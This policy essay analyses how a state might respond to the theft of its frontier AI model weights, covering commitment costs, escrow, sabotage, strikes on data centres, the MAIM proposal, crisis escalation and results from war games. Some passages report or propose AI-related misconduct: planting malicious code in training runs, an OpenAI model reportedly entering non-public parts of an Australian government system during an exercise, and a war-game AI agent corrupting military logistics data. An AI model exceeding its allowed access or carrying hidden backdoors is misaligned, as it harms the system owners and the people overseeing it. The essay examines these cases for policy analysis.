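A government can support a promise by accepting some cost, and Patell and Guest discuss four kinds. The table gives examples for a victim that promises to leave the thief alone after the thief deletes the model.

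| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Can it avoid the cost by keeping its promise? | Possible example after a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | The victim pays to build a joint monitoring centre |
| Installment | Later | No | The victim pays to run the centre each year |
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks the promise | Yes | The victim's president makes a public promise and would lose face by breaking it |
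| Reducible | Now | Yes, it gets the money back | The victim deposits money with a third country |

Sunk and installment costs do not work well because an aggressive government would also pay them to gain time to become dominant. Once dominant, it would have as much to gain from breaking its promise as if it had paid nothing. Tying hands is better in theory, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival, and other countries would have little leverage over a state that dominated them. Patell and Guest consider reducible costs more promising, if the sums are large enough.

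Their appendix models this as a game. The rival can attack now, in which case each side loses c, or it can wait. If it waits, the first state becomes dominant and decides whether to exploit the rival. An aggressive government gains V by doing so, and the rival loses L, which is more than c. If the government would lose m by breaking its promise, it breaks it only when V is greater than m. So if V is 50, a penalty of 20 is too small to protect the rival, which needs one of at least 50. If the government has instead irrecoverably given up 20 before deciding, it ends up with 30 if it exploits the rival and −20 if it does not. The difference is still 50, so the earlier loss does not affect its decision.

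In the basic game, the rival learns nothing about a government's intentions from its promise, since an aggressive government would make the same promise to avoid an attack. The rival can still trust the promise if the penalty for breaking it is large enough, because even an aggressive government would then be better off keeping its word. Patell and Guest find one exception. An aggressive government might be so afraid of its rival catching up that it would rather fight now than hold back later. If the penalty were high enough, it would refuse to make the promise, which would reveal its intentions.

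Patell and Guest model the type shift problem by supposing that a restrained government has a probability p of turning aggressive and exploiting its rival. The rival waits only if its expected loss from exploitation, p × L, is no more than c, its loss from a war now. If it would lose 10 from a war now and 100 from exploitation, it attacks when p is above 10%. Patell and Guest present this as a way for a promise backed by a penalty to fail. In their model, though, a penalty of at least V, the value of domination, would restrain the new leaders too. A change of leaders matters only if the penalty was already too small or if the new leaders value domination more than the old ones did.

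A state could also make it impossible for itself to break its promise, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. For example, it could build AI that refuses to help attack other countries, or weapons that cannot fire until an enemy attacks. They see several difficulties with this:

- Developers cannot yet make AI refuse requests reliably.
- The rival would have to be sure that there were no secret systems without these limits.
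- An AI that refused to design weapons might still make scientific discoveries that others could turn into weapons.
- It might also help to build a successor without the same limits.

For the near future, Patell and Guest suggest more modest steps, such as holding regular talks, appointing officials known for restraint and requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike. Each step is weak alone, but together they might be enough to reassure a rival. A real rival would be unsure whether total dominance was possible, whether the United States would achieve it and whether it would abuse that power. The rival might also need reassurance for only a few years, until it caught up.

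Patell and Guest do not discuss theft, so applying their model to it is an inference. Instead of trusting the victim, the thief could keep the stolen system and accept the punishment. Suppose the punishment would do the thief 10 units of harm, and domination by the victim would do it 100. Even if the system had no other value, the thief would delete it only if doing so raised the risk of domination by less than 10 percentage points. A demand for deletion alone might well meet this condition, because the thief's own research would continue, but a demand that also stopped the research probably would not. The victim has the same reasons to doubt the thief's promises, since the thief's leaders can change too, and it may have used the stolen system to speed up research that will make it stronger later.

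### Designs for a settlement

The two sides could exchange concessions in stages, so that neither would lose much if the other stopped. For example, the thief might open one data centre to inspectors, and the victim might unfreeze one company's assets in return. This works as long as each side expects to gain more from the remaining stages than from cheating at the current one. But deletion, the most important step, cannot be split up, because a thief that has deleted nine of its ten copies still has the model. The thief would want most of the victim's concessions before it deleted the last copy, and the victim would want to make most of them afterwards.

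A third party could solve that problem by holding the payment. The United States and Iran used this arrangement in January 1981 to end the embassy hostage crisis. The United States moved about $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an escrow account at the Bank of England, which released the money once Algeria, the go-between, had confirmed that the 52 hostages had left Iran. The two governments deeply distrusted each other, but neither had to act first. The same arrangement should work for a stolen model if inspectors could confirm its deletion as surely as Algeria could confirm the hostages' departure.

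A deposit of money would not guarantee good behaviour after it was returned, because the state would then have nothing left to lose. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could instead keep some of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The chips could stay there indefinitely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. After a theft, both sides could make this kind of deposit. But the deposits would have to be very large, and a powerful state might take its chips back by force. A state that ran its best model on chips abroad would also give spies another place to steal it from.

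The two sides could also agree on automatic penalties. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, any remaining member could report a serious violation to the UN Security Council, and sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them off. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025. But the United States faced no similar penalty when it left the deal in 2018 under a new president, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to its limits. A thief would probably insist on penalties that applied to both sides.

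If the state that stole the model refused to delete it, both governments could still accept limits on its use, such as a ban on attacking power grids. Inspectors would struggle to check compliance, but the agreement would depend less on trust because each side could retaliate if the other broke it.

Under shared access, the thief would delete its copy and pay to use the model through the victim's own service. The thief would lose less and have less reason to steal again, and the victim could cut off its access if it did. But the thief might keep a secret copy in case the victim cut off access in a crisis. It could also distil the model through the service, as Chinese companies have allegedly been doing.

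Access to chips is probably a better ongoing incentive. Unlike a model, chips cannot be copied, and the victim could sell them in batches, releasing each one only if the thief had complied since the last. The victim could not take back chips it had already delivered, but it could rent the thief computing power in a third country and end the arrangement after a violation. However, more computing power would help the thief catch up. Ordinary trade would be less risky, but companies and voters who depended on it might object if their government cut it off to punish a violation.

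### Mutual restraint and the objection that it rewards theft

A broader agreement might make a crisis over a theft less dangerous. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND researcher Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, but accepts that they trust each other too little for promises to be enough. Mazarr therefore also recommends that the United States gather better intelligence on Chinese AI, keep investing so that it does not fall far behind, and above all make itself harder to hurt, for example by dispersing its data centres and securing its infrastructure.

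The proposal depends on Mazarr's expectation that superintelligence will arrive through many small and uneven steps, with no single advance giving one country complete dominance. Mazarr does not discuss theft, but if this expectation is right, the victim should be able to tolerate losing one model and could accept an imperfect settlement. If one model could give its owner a decisive advantage, the case for restraint would be much weaker.

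One objection to restraint is that it rewards theft. A promise not to attack would give a thief less to fear, and a generous settlement would show other governments that stealing a model is a good way to get chips or trade concessions. Patell and Guest answer a similar complaint about concessions to rivals by pointing out that the United States would show restraint for its own benefit, to avoid a terrible war. That is a good reason to settle a crisis that has already begun, but the settlement would still encourage the next thief.

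The victim can limit the problem by keeping its concessions small. Suppose that the thief gained 3 from using the model before deleting it, and lost 4 from sanctions during the crisis. Any concession worth more than 1 would leave the thief better off than if it had not stolen the model. Relaxing chip controls that predate the theft would count towards that limit, but lifting the sanctions that the victim imposed over the theft would not, because it would only restore what the thief had before. The victim could keep a concession above the limit secret from other governments, but the thief would still know that it had gained from stealing the model.

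## What sabotage and military strikes could achieve

If the victim of an AI theft cannot get a settlement, it may turn to force. According to Burdette and Demelash, the pressure to attack depends partly on how well an attack would work. An attack could aim to destroy every copy of the stolen weights, or only the chips, buildings and power supplies that the thief needs to run them. Force is unlikely to destroy every copy, except perhaps in the first days after the theft. It could deny the thief much of its compute for a while, but only through attacks large enough to risk a war.

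### Copies and compute

Suppose the thief keeps five copies in five places, and the victim knows about all of them. If an attack has an independent 90% chance of destroying each copy, it has about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of destroying all five.

| Number of copies | All destroyed, if each attack works 90% of the time | All destroyed, if each attack works 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% |
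| 5 | 59% | 95% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 61% |

The attacks might not be independent. If one informant supplied all five locations, they might all be right or all be wrong, in which case the chance of complete success would be 90%. At the other extreme, if no two attacks ever failed together, it would be 50%. A bigger problem is that the victim may not know every location. If there is a 30% chance of an unknown sixth copy, the chance of complete success falls from 59% to 41%.

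Now suppose the five places are data centres, each with a fifth of the thief's compute. The same attack has a 92% chance of destroying at least four of them, which would eliminate at least 80% of that compute. But if even one copy of the model survives, the thief still has the whole model and can duplicate it within hours.

Even a deep cut in compute might leave the thief able to use what it stole. One copy of a frontier model needs about 32 chips, on the estimate given earlier. A thief that lost 90% of its million chips could still run about 3,000 copies on the remaining 100,000, if it gave up nearly all other uses of them. An attack on compute, like chip monitoring, therefore protects the victim mainly against the thief's large projects.

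Shutting down the thief's compute temporarily could still help, because a stolen model goes out of date. If the theft saved the thief five months of development, shutting its large data centres for five months might roughly cancel the gain. But the attack would also stop the thief's own models and any bank and hospital systems running in the same buildings. The thief would lose much more than it had stolen, and would probably see the attack as aimed at its whole AI industry.

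The table gives rough judgements for each forcible option, from the mildest to the most severe.

| Option | Could it destroy every copy? | What could it do to the thief's compute? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber sabotage | Only if every copy is on a network the victim can reach | Disrupt it for days or months |
| Covert physical sabotage | Only with help from someone who knows where every copy is | Damage a few sites for weeks or months |
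| Blockade of chips or energy | No | Slow its growth over months or years |
| Strikes on data centres | Very unlikely after the first days | Cut it heavily for months or longer, if the attacker can hit enough sites |
| General war | Not reliably, even then | Destroy most of it |

### Cyber and covert sabotage

States already break into each other's networks, so cyber sabotage would be less shocking than any other use of force. It is also the only option that could plausibly delete a stolen file without hurting anyone. Hackers can't reach a copy on a disk in a safe, so sabotage would be most likely to work immediately after the theft, when the thief might have only one or two copies, stored on machines connected to the internet.

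The victim might do better to make the thief distrust the model. Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy suggests that China could plant malicious code in American training runs, or merely claim to have, and that the United States might then hesitate to use its own models for sensitive work. The victim of a theft could make a similar claim more convincingly, because it built the model. The claim would apply to every copy, including those the victim could not find. But the thief could still use the model for work that the thief's own engineers could check, and the victim would have to persuade its customers that the same weights were safe for them.

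The best-known case of cyber sabotage is Stuxnet, a program the United States and Israel reportedly wrote to damage Iran's uranium centrifuges. It probably broke about 1,000 of them around the end of 2009. American officials later estimated it had delayed Iran by 18 months to two years, but some independent analysts thought the delay was much shorter. Iran's output of enriched uranium kept rising, and Iran also learned to look for such attacks.

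Covert physical sabotage has a similar record. In April 1979 saboteurs, widely thought to be Israeli, blew up parts of a reactor that France was about to ship to Iraq. France repaired the damage and delivered the reactor the following year. Gunmen and bombers killed several Iranian nuclear scientists between 2010 and 2020, and Iran trained others. Killing AI engineers after a theft would be even less useful, because the stolen file would remain intact and the surviving engineers would still know how to run it.

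Sabotage that is small enough to hide or deny may also have limited effects, as Mueller points out in a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. Mueller adds that some attacks on AI would cost very little, so a state might try them even if they would probably fail. Good defences are therefore less likely to deter a hacker than to deter an army. So a victim might sabotage the thief repeatedly without expecting any single attempt to succeed.

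### Blockade

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that the supply chains for the best AI chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. Like the chip controls discussed earlier, a blockage would slow a thief's expansion but would not affect the chips or weights it already had.

A naval blockade of China would add little to export controls. Chips are small enough to arrive by air or overland, and China makes some of its own. Cutting off energy imports would hurt China's economy long before its data centres, because the country generates most of its electricity from domestic coal, hydropower, wind and solar. A blockade is also a use of force, so the United States would risk war, and the effect would be slow and partial.

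If the United States had stolen a Chinese model, a blockade would be a much stronger weapon. American developers depend on advanced chips made in Taiwan, so a Chinese blockade of the island could slow the growth of American computing more than any American blockade could slow China's. China would be unlikely to start one over a theft alone because of the risks. But if it were already considering action against Taiwan, the theft of its best model might give it another reason to act.

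### Strikes on data centres

Frontier data centres are difficult to protect. Hendrycks and Khoja say the centres are so large and give off so much heat that developers can't easily put them underground. Mazarr replies that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

The number of sites an attacker would have to hit depends on the purpose of the strike. To interrupt the training of a new frontier model, it might need to hit only a few of the largest sites. To stop a thief from running a stolen model, it would have to hit nearly every site with a few dozen suitable chips, and there could be thousands of such sites. Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the owner could rebuild destroyed data centres or move training elsewhere.

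The first real test of such strikes came in March 2026, while the United States and Israel were bombing Iran. Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged one in Bahrain. Banks and other businesses lost service, and Amazon advised its customers to move their work to other regions. The attacks showed that fairly cheap weapons can shut down a data centre, and that its users can move elsewhere. An article on Defense.info argues that the United States has the same vulnerability in a more concentrated form, a few miles from the Pentagon.

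### General war

General war would destroy much more compute, but the victim still could not count on destroying every copy of the stolen system. An occupying army could search the country for copies, as the US-led coalition searched Iraq for weapons after 2003, but no state could safely occupy a thief state that had nuclear weapons.

Delaney's most extreme option is to detonate nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere. The resulting electromagnetic pulse would damage power grids and electronics across a continent, which Delaney thinks could set AI development back by years. It would also cut off electricity to hundreds of millions of people and invite nuclear retaliation, which would do far more damage to the state whose model was stolen than the theft could.

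Attacks on AI would make more military sense in a war that had begun for another reason. Mueller notes that if the United States and China were fighting over Taiwan, either might attack the other's AI industry to weaken it or force concessions. A stolen model could then become one target among many, and the attacker could consider the strikes worthwhile even if some copies survived.

### The record of strikes on nuclear programmes

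Governments have often considered bombing a rival's nuclear programme and have sometimes done it. Such a programme resembles a stolen AI system in some ways. Its reactors and enrichment plants, like data centres, are large and take years to build, while knowledge and small stocks of material are easy to hide.

The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964. In July 1963 President Kennedy had an envoy ask Khrushchev whether the Soviet Union would take action against it or accept American action, but Khrushchev was not interested. A State Department study the next year estimated that an attack would delay China by perhaps four or five years at best, and that the United States probably could not find every important site. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation.

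China tested its first bomb on 16 October. American analysts had expected the test somewhat later and thought the bomb would use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium. An American attack would have relied on the same analysts to identify which plants mattered.

In 1969, after deadly clashes on their border, the Soviet Union threatened China's nuclear programme. That August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on Chinese nuclear sites. Moscow put similar questions to foreign communist parties, and the reports reached Beijing. China agreed to talks about the border, which is why Downes and Glaser count this threat as a success. But China kept its nuclear weapons and carried out two more tests that September.

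On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed the French-built Osirak reactor near Baghdad. Iraq never rebuilt it, but experts disagree about whether the strike delayed an Iraqi bomb. French technicians and international inspectors were watching Osirak, which would have made it hard to use for weapons. After the strike, Iraq started a much larger secret programme to enrich uranium. A former Iraqi nuclear scientist said that the programme's staff grew from about 400 to 7,000. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, drawing on Iraqi sources, argues that the bombing turned a hesitant effort into a determined one.

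Iraq's nuclear programme continued until the 1991 Gulf War. American planners began that war with two nuclear sites on their target list. UN inspectors later found more than 20, and the inspectors, not the bombing, uncovered and dismantled most of the programme.

The strike on Syria was more successful. On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor that Syria had been building in secret in its eastern desert with North Korean help. Israel had first asked the United States to attack, but President George W. Bush declined because American intelligence was confident that the building was a reactor but not that Syria had a weapons programme. Syria is not known to have tried to rebuild the reactor, and civil war broke out there four years after the strike.

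Israel said nothing publicly about the raid for more than a decade, while Syria denied that the building had been a reactor and cleared the site. This silence made it easier for President Bashar al-Assad not to retaliate. A state that had denied stealing a model might likewise prefer to accept its loss without public complaint, but only if the attack was small enough to hide. But Syria's programme depended on one building and one foreign supplier, while a state that stole a model might have several copies and its own engineers.

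Israel attacked Iran's nuclear programme on 13 June 2025, and American bombers hit three of its main nuclear sites nine days later. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the strikes had delayed the programme by a few months, while the Pentagon said in July that the delay was closer to two years. The strikes heavily damaged the enrichment plants, but international inspectors lost track of about 440 kilograms of uranium that Iran had already enriched to 60%, stored in containers that would fit in a few cars. That uranium would be enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

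Iran suspended most of its cooperation with the inspectors, so outsiders knew less about the programme than before the attack. Eight months after the first campaign, the United States and Israel decided that they needed another. It began on 28 February 2026, lasted longer than the first, and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and several Gulf states. When a ceasefire took effect in April, the governments were still arguing about the enriched uranium.

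In these cases force worked best against large buildings and worst against small or hidden targets. A file of weights is easier to hide than uranium and, unlike uranium, can be copied. None of the three countries bombed had nuclear weapons. The United States held back from attacking China when China was about to get them, and the Soviet Union held back when China had a few.

The case for force seems somewhat stronger after the theft of an AI model than after the theft of a bomb design, which works as well ten years later. A delay of a year or two would make the stolen model obsolete, unless the thief had already used it to build something better. But the victim would gain much of that benefit just by waiting.

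### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The most influential proposal for using sabotage against AI came from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the research organisation Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They argued that any great power would sabotage a rival's project rather than let that rival gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost everything. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that restrains nuclear powers.

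MAIM includes a ladder of increasingly severe actions. A state would begin by spying on its rival. It would then covertly sabotage the training of a model, and later launch open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply. If these failed, it might physically attack the data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Moving gradually is meant to show the rival that it has crossed a line while there is still time to negotiate. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also wanted states to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

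"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) as a way to stop a rival's bid for dominance, not to reverse a theft. Such a bid needs a great deal of compute in a few places for months, and sabotage at any point can spoil the work. A thief already has a finished model, so there is no training run to interrupt. MAIM would fit better if the thief used the stolen model to automate its AI research on a large scale. That would need large data centres, which the victim could probably see and disrupt. A victim that gave up on deletion could still threaten to sabotage such a project.

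MAIM also gives a reason to tolerate theft, because its proponents fear a large gap between rivals and stealing the leader's model closes that gap. A comment posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article calls weight theft "arguably a type of maiming attack" for this reason. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. On this view, an American developer that made theft impossible might put its country in more danger of attack. Delaney accordingly lists stopping short of SL5, the highest security level, as a policy for people who want MAIM to work.

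Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims and gives a probability for each. China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence (70%). If so, it would carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months (60%). The United States would then back down instead of risking a world war (60%). Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three hold. The figures are one analyst's guesses, but they show that MAIM could fail even if each step is more likely than not.

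### Can a threat of sabotage work?

MAIM requires each state to know how far its rival has got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) questions whether states can know this. Chips and data centres are visible, but better algorithms are not, which is partly why DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025. Progress might also come too quickly for spies to follow, or be spread across many laboratories. A state that mistook a new cloud computing service for a dangerous project might attack without cause, while one that missed a real breakthrough might respond too late. Spying to avoid these mistakes could look like an attempt to steal the technology.

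Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put months or years between automated AI research and superintelligence, which would leave time to react. They also argue that a threat can work without a precise red line. The United States has never specified exactly which cyberattacks on its infrastructure would bring nuclear retaliation, yet no rival has taken down its power grid.

That argument is a reasonable defence of deterrence, but it is less helpful to a victim of theft. The victim would not know whether the thief had complied, even if the thief knew exactly what the victim wanted. False alarms would be especially likely because the thief's own next model might look as if it were derived from the stolen one.

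A more basic objection is that sabotage may be a weak punishment. In a 2025 critique, the RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argued that a state loses about as much by halting an AI project as by having a rival destroy it, so the threat gives the state little reason to stop. Likewise, if the victim of a theft threatens only to destroy the stolen copy, the thief risks nothing by refusing, since it would also lose the model by complying. In the compliance rule given earlier, D is then no larger than V, so the thief never complies.

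A threat would work only if the victim aimed it at something the thief valued other than the stolen file, such as its data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some states might press on regardless, but reply that the threat would still force a rival to spend money on protection, and that a rival which hardened its project and refused to negotiate would reveal its intentions. But a thief would need to spend very little, because it can protect a file for the price of a few disks.

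The critics also doubt that a government would carry out its threat. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the United States said in 2018 it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might therefore think sabotaging American AI is more dangerous than tolerating it. Mazarr and colleagues warn that two states watching each other for signs of a breakthrough could create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja think this danger comes from the race itself, and that agreed rules for sabotage would reduce it.

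The danger would exist without MAIM. But no government has agreed to such rules, and a crisis over a theft would be a bad time to negotiate them. The state whose system was stolen would have to decide whether to attack while the ordinary rules still applied, and under those rules a missile strike on a data centre is an act of war.

### How a state could discourage an attack

Mueller examines how a state could avert attacks on its AI. After a theft, the thief would want to do this, and so would the victim, whose data centres would be obvious targets for retaliation. Mueller groups the options into three approaches.

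A state that tries to "protect and preempt" can hide, harden or spread out its AI facilities so that an attack seems unlikely to succeed. It must pay for most of this in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever is still exposed. The state can also damage a rival's ability to attack before the rival acts, but this could start the war the state wanted to avoid.

A state can instead "threaten and respond", by promising to retaliate. The United States and China already have the forces to do this, so it may cost them less than protecting everything. But it works poorly against covert attacks, because the state may not know whom to punish. The threat to retaliate in kind may also be too weak. A state that is behind in AI might accept losing some of its own data centres if it could destroy a rival's more valuable ones.

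Mueller's remaining approach is to "reassure and reward", which makes peace more attractive to the rival. This might include sharing technology or deliberately leaving some AI facilities vulnerable. It has the trust problems described in the previous section, and works best when the benefits are continuous and depend on good behaviour.

A state would probably combine all three, but they can conflict. It cannot both protect its data centres as well as possible and leave them exposed to reassure its rival. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend keeping data centres away from civilians, but putting them near civilians would make escalation after an attack more believable. Mueller favours steps that serve one aim without harming the others, such as improving the state's ability to identify who carried out an attack. Mueller also advises a country that is ahead in AI not to exaggerate the military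 power AI will bring, because a frightened rival is more likely to strike.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States protect itself by making its AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter new military threats that a rival's AI makes possible. The aim is to avoid disaster however the AI race goes, without trying to win it or slow it down.

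Rideout suits a theft better than MAIM does because it works just as well if the victim has failed to find some of the copies or was wrong about the theft altogether. The victim could start by fixing the flaws that its own copy of the model finds. The main drawback is that these fixes take time and money, and the thief might use the model before they are finished. Rideout would also do nothing about economic losses.

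American advisers have not ruled out force, however. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommended in August that the government run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Wilkins (2026) reported this under the headline *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, which went further than the recommendation. Officials could just as easily conclude from an exercise that strikes would be a mistake, especially if they had to explain how they would find every copy and what they would do the day after the attack.

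In the same report, Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first. He argues that China's own alleged record of stealing American technology would justify this, but notes that for decades American intelligence has not been organised to steal technological secrets. CNAS also doubts that AGI would automatically bring geopolitical dominance, which weakens the case for bombing a country to prevent it. If the United States stole the technology, China would have to decide whether to strike American data centres, and would have the same difficulty finding the copies.

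## How a crisis could escalate or be contained

A war over a stolen AI model could start without either government deciding to fight one. Each might take steps that it considered limited, and the other might misread them or feel obliged to respond more forcefully. Evidence from past cyber operations, military crises and policy exercises mostly suggests that governments stop well short of war, but much of it dates from before AI could do skilled hacking.

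### The theft in *AI 2027*

The best-known account of such a crisis is *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario from April 2025 about how superintelligence might arrive. It was developed by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and was restarted many times before the story seemed plausible to its writers.

In the story, China steals the best model of a fictional American company in early 2027. An AI system monitoring the company's network detects an unusual transfer, and the company tells the White House. The president authorises cyberattacks on the Chinese developer instead of demanding deletion. These do little damage, because China has moved much of its compute into a heavily guarded zone and disconnected it from outside networks. Both countries then move forces around Taiwan to show that they are serious, while the Chinese developer rushes to get the stolen model running efficiently. Later,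 American officials ask for plans to strike Chinese data centres.

The scenario helps show how one step might lead to another, but it is not evidence that any of the steps would happen. It also leaves out two of the hardest problems, because the victim notices the theft immediately and has no real doubt about who did it.

### How a dispute could spread

An ultimatum might lead the thief to use the model sooner. Suppose the thief would gain 10 by testing the model for a month before using it, and only 6 by using it immediately. Without a threat, it would wait. If an ultimatum convinces it that there is a 50% chance of losing its data centres within the month, waiting is worth only 5, so it would use the model immediately. In this example, any chance above 40% is enough. A thief in a hurry might connect a poorly tested model to military networks, or launch a cyberattack before the victim had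 fixed the flaws that the model could exploit.

Predictions about how a crisis over a stolen AI system would unfold are mostly inference. In the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet crews kept working fast on the launch sites after Kennedy demanded that the sites be dismantled, so a threat can lead a state to speed up its preparations. But the Soviets did not fire the missiles, and Khrushchev agreed within days to withdraw them.

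There is better evidence that governments misread cyber intrusions. To delete the stolen file, the victim would have to break into the thief's networks, and that access might also let it shut those networks down. If the file were on military computers, the thief's officers could conclude that the victim was preparing for war. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), the political scientist Ben Buchanan described how states often break into each other's networks for defensive reasons, but the target can't easily tell a defensive intrusion from preparation for an attack. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reviews dozens of claims about the character of cyber conflict, including that attackers struggle to signal their intentions and that cyber weapons are well suited to a first strike.

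In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into many American military computers. Some officials suspected that Iraq was trying to disrupt the deployment. Within weeks, investigators traced the intrusions to two teenagers in California and one in Israel. The United States did not attack anyone over the intrusions, so the case is evidence that officials can misread an intrusion during a crisis, but not that such a misreading leads to war.

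AI adds another possible source of error, because a model may break into a system without any government ordering it to. During an internal exercise in June 2026, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Australia, an American ally, had no reason to suspect an attack. If a stolen model did the same to an American system during a crisis, officials might well assume that the thief's government had ordered it.

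Military signals around Taiwan would be dangerous for a similar reason. China might show resolve by sending much the same ships and aircraft it would use in a blockade, and American forces sent in reply could look like preparation to intervene. Both governments have sent such signals before. In March 1996 China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan, and the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups to the region. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island, China held large exercises around it and again fired missiles into nearby waters. Neither crisis led to fighting. The idea that a theft would provoke another crisis is only an inference.

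A cyber reprisal at the same time would make the signals harder to interpret. In *Red Kraken*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes its game in which an AI agent played China in a crisis over Taiwan. The agent disrupted the contractors that the American military depends on for transport. When the American players kept trying to defend a broad range of systems, the agent targeted undefended software for forecasting demand and scheduling cargo, and corrupted the information the Americans used to make decisions. If American commanders found such tampering during a dispute over a stolen model, they could reasonably fear that an attack on Taiwan was next.

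The course of a crisis would depend heavily on the state of relations when the victim discovered the theft. Relations were fairly calm when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Outlook India's *Trump Xi Taiwan* (2026) reported that, according to the official Chinese account, Xi urged Trump to do the right thing on Taiwan and Trump said that the United States did not support Taiwanese independence. China Military's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi also spoke of a relationship of "strategic stability". Two leaders who had invested in good relations would have a reason to play down a theft. If their countries were already close to fighting over Taiwan, each would be more likely to see the other's moves as preparation for war.

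Leaders could also trap themselves by making an ultimatum public. Fearon argued in 1994 that leaders who make public threats and then back down lose support at home, which political scientists call an audience cost. In experiments by Michael Tomz, Americans thought less of a president who threatened force and backed down than of one who had stayed out from the beginning.

It is less clear that leaders fight to avoid public disapproval for backing down. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard looked for this effect in past crises and concluded in 2011 that leaders usually keep their threats vague enough to back out of, and that the public cares more about the policy itself than about whether leaders follow through on their threats. Surveys in China by Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston suggest that Chinese leaders could reduce disapproval of backing down, for example by presenting it as consistent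 with China's peaceful character.

Because deletion is so hard to verify, both sides would also find it easier to back down, unless the victim had already published detailed evidence against the thief. The victim's president could accept the thief's assurances and declare success, since nobody could prove that a copy remained. The thief's government could keep denying that it ever had the model.

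Finally, the thief could try to deter an attack by threatening to publish the weights. It could carry out this threat easily from any copy that survived. Anyone with a few dozen suitable chips could then run the model, and the victim would lose its lead over every other country as well. The thief might not have to admit the theft. A Chinese company, for instance, could release a modified version as its own work, since Chinese developers already publish many of their models.

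No government is known to have threatened to publish stolen model weights, so this path is inference too. Publishing the weights would also hurt the thief, because its other enemies and its own criminals could download them. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers showed how much damage publication can do when it released hacking tools stolen from the NSA in 2016 and 2017. North Korean hackers used one of the tools in WannaCry, and Russian hackers used it in NotPetya, two programs that spread around the world in 2017. The White House estimated that NotPetya alone caused about $10 billion of damage. A victim that believed the threat would have another reason not to attack, because it could hardly be sure of destroying every copy.

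### What players have chosen in exercises

Policy exercises give some idea of how officials might react. In RAND's "Day After AGI" games, participants play senior American officials advising the president during an AI crisis. RAND has run hundreds of such simulations, according to its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants learn from American intelligence that China plans to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. An American company then claims to have passed the threshold for AGI and asks for government support. Participants who thought a country would gain an advantage by reaching AGI first called for a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing normal government procedures. They also gave more serious thought to options that could help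 American developers but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Participants who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

After a theft, officials would probably divide in the same way. Those who thought the model gave its owner a lasting advantage would accept much more risk to get it deleted, even if everyone agreed on who had taken it.

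Attribution mattered more in Robot Insurgency, a scenario in which rogue AI agents carry out a worldwide cyberattack. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) found that participants across four runs favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent. A government that suspected a theft but did not know whether a state or a criminal group was behind it would face a similar problem. If it blamed an innocent country, it could start a second dispute.

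RAND's Cyber Surprise scenario may be closer to a crisis over a stolen model. Its players reportedly favoured acquiring the rival's model and disrupting the rival's operations. If so, officials who would be outraged by a theft might recommend one when their own country was behind.

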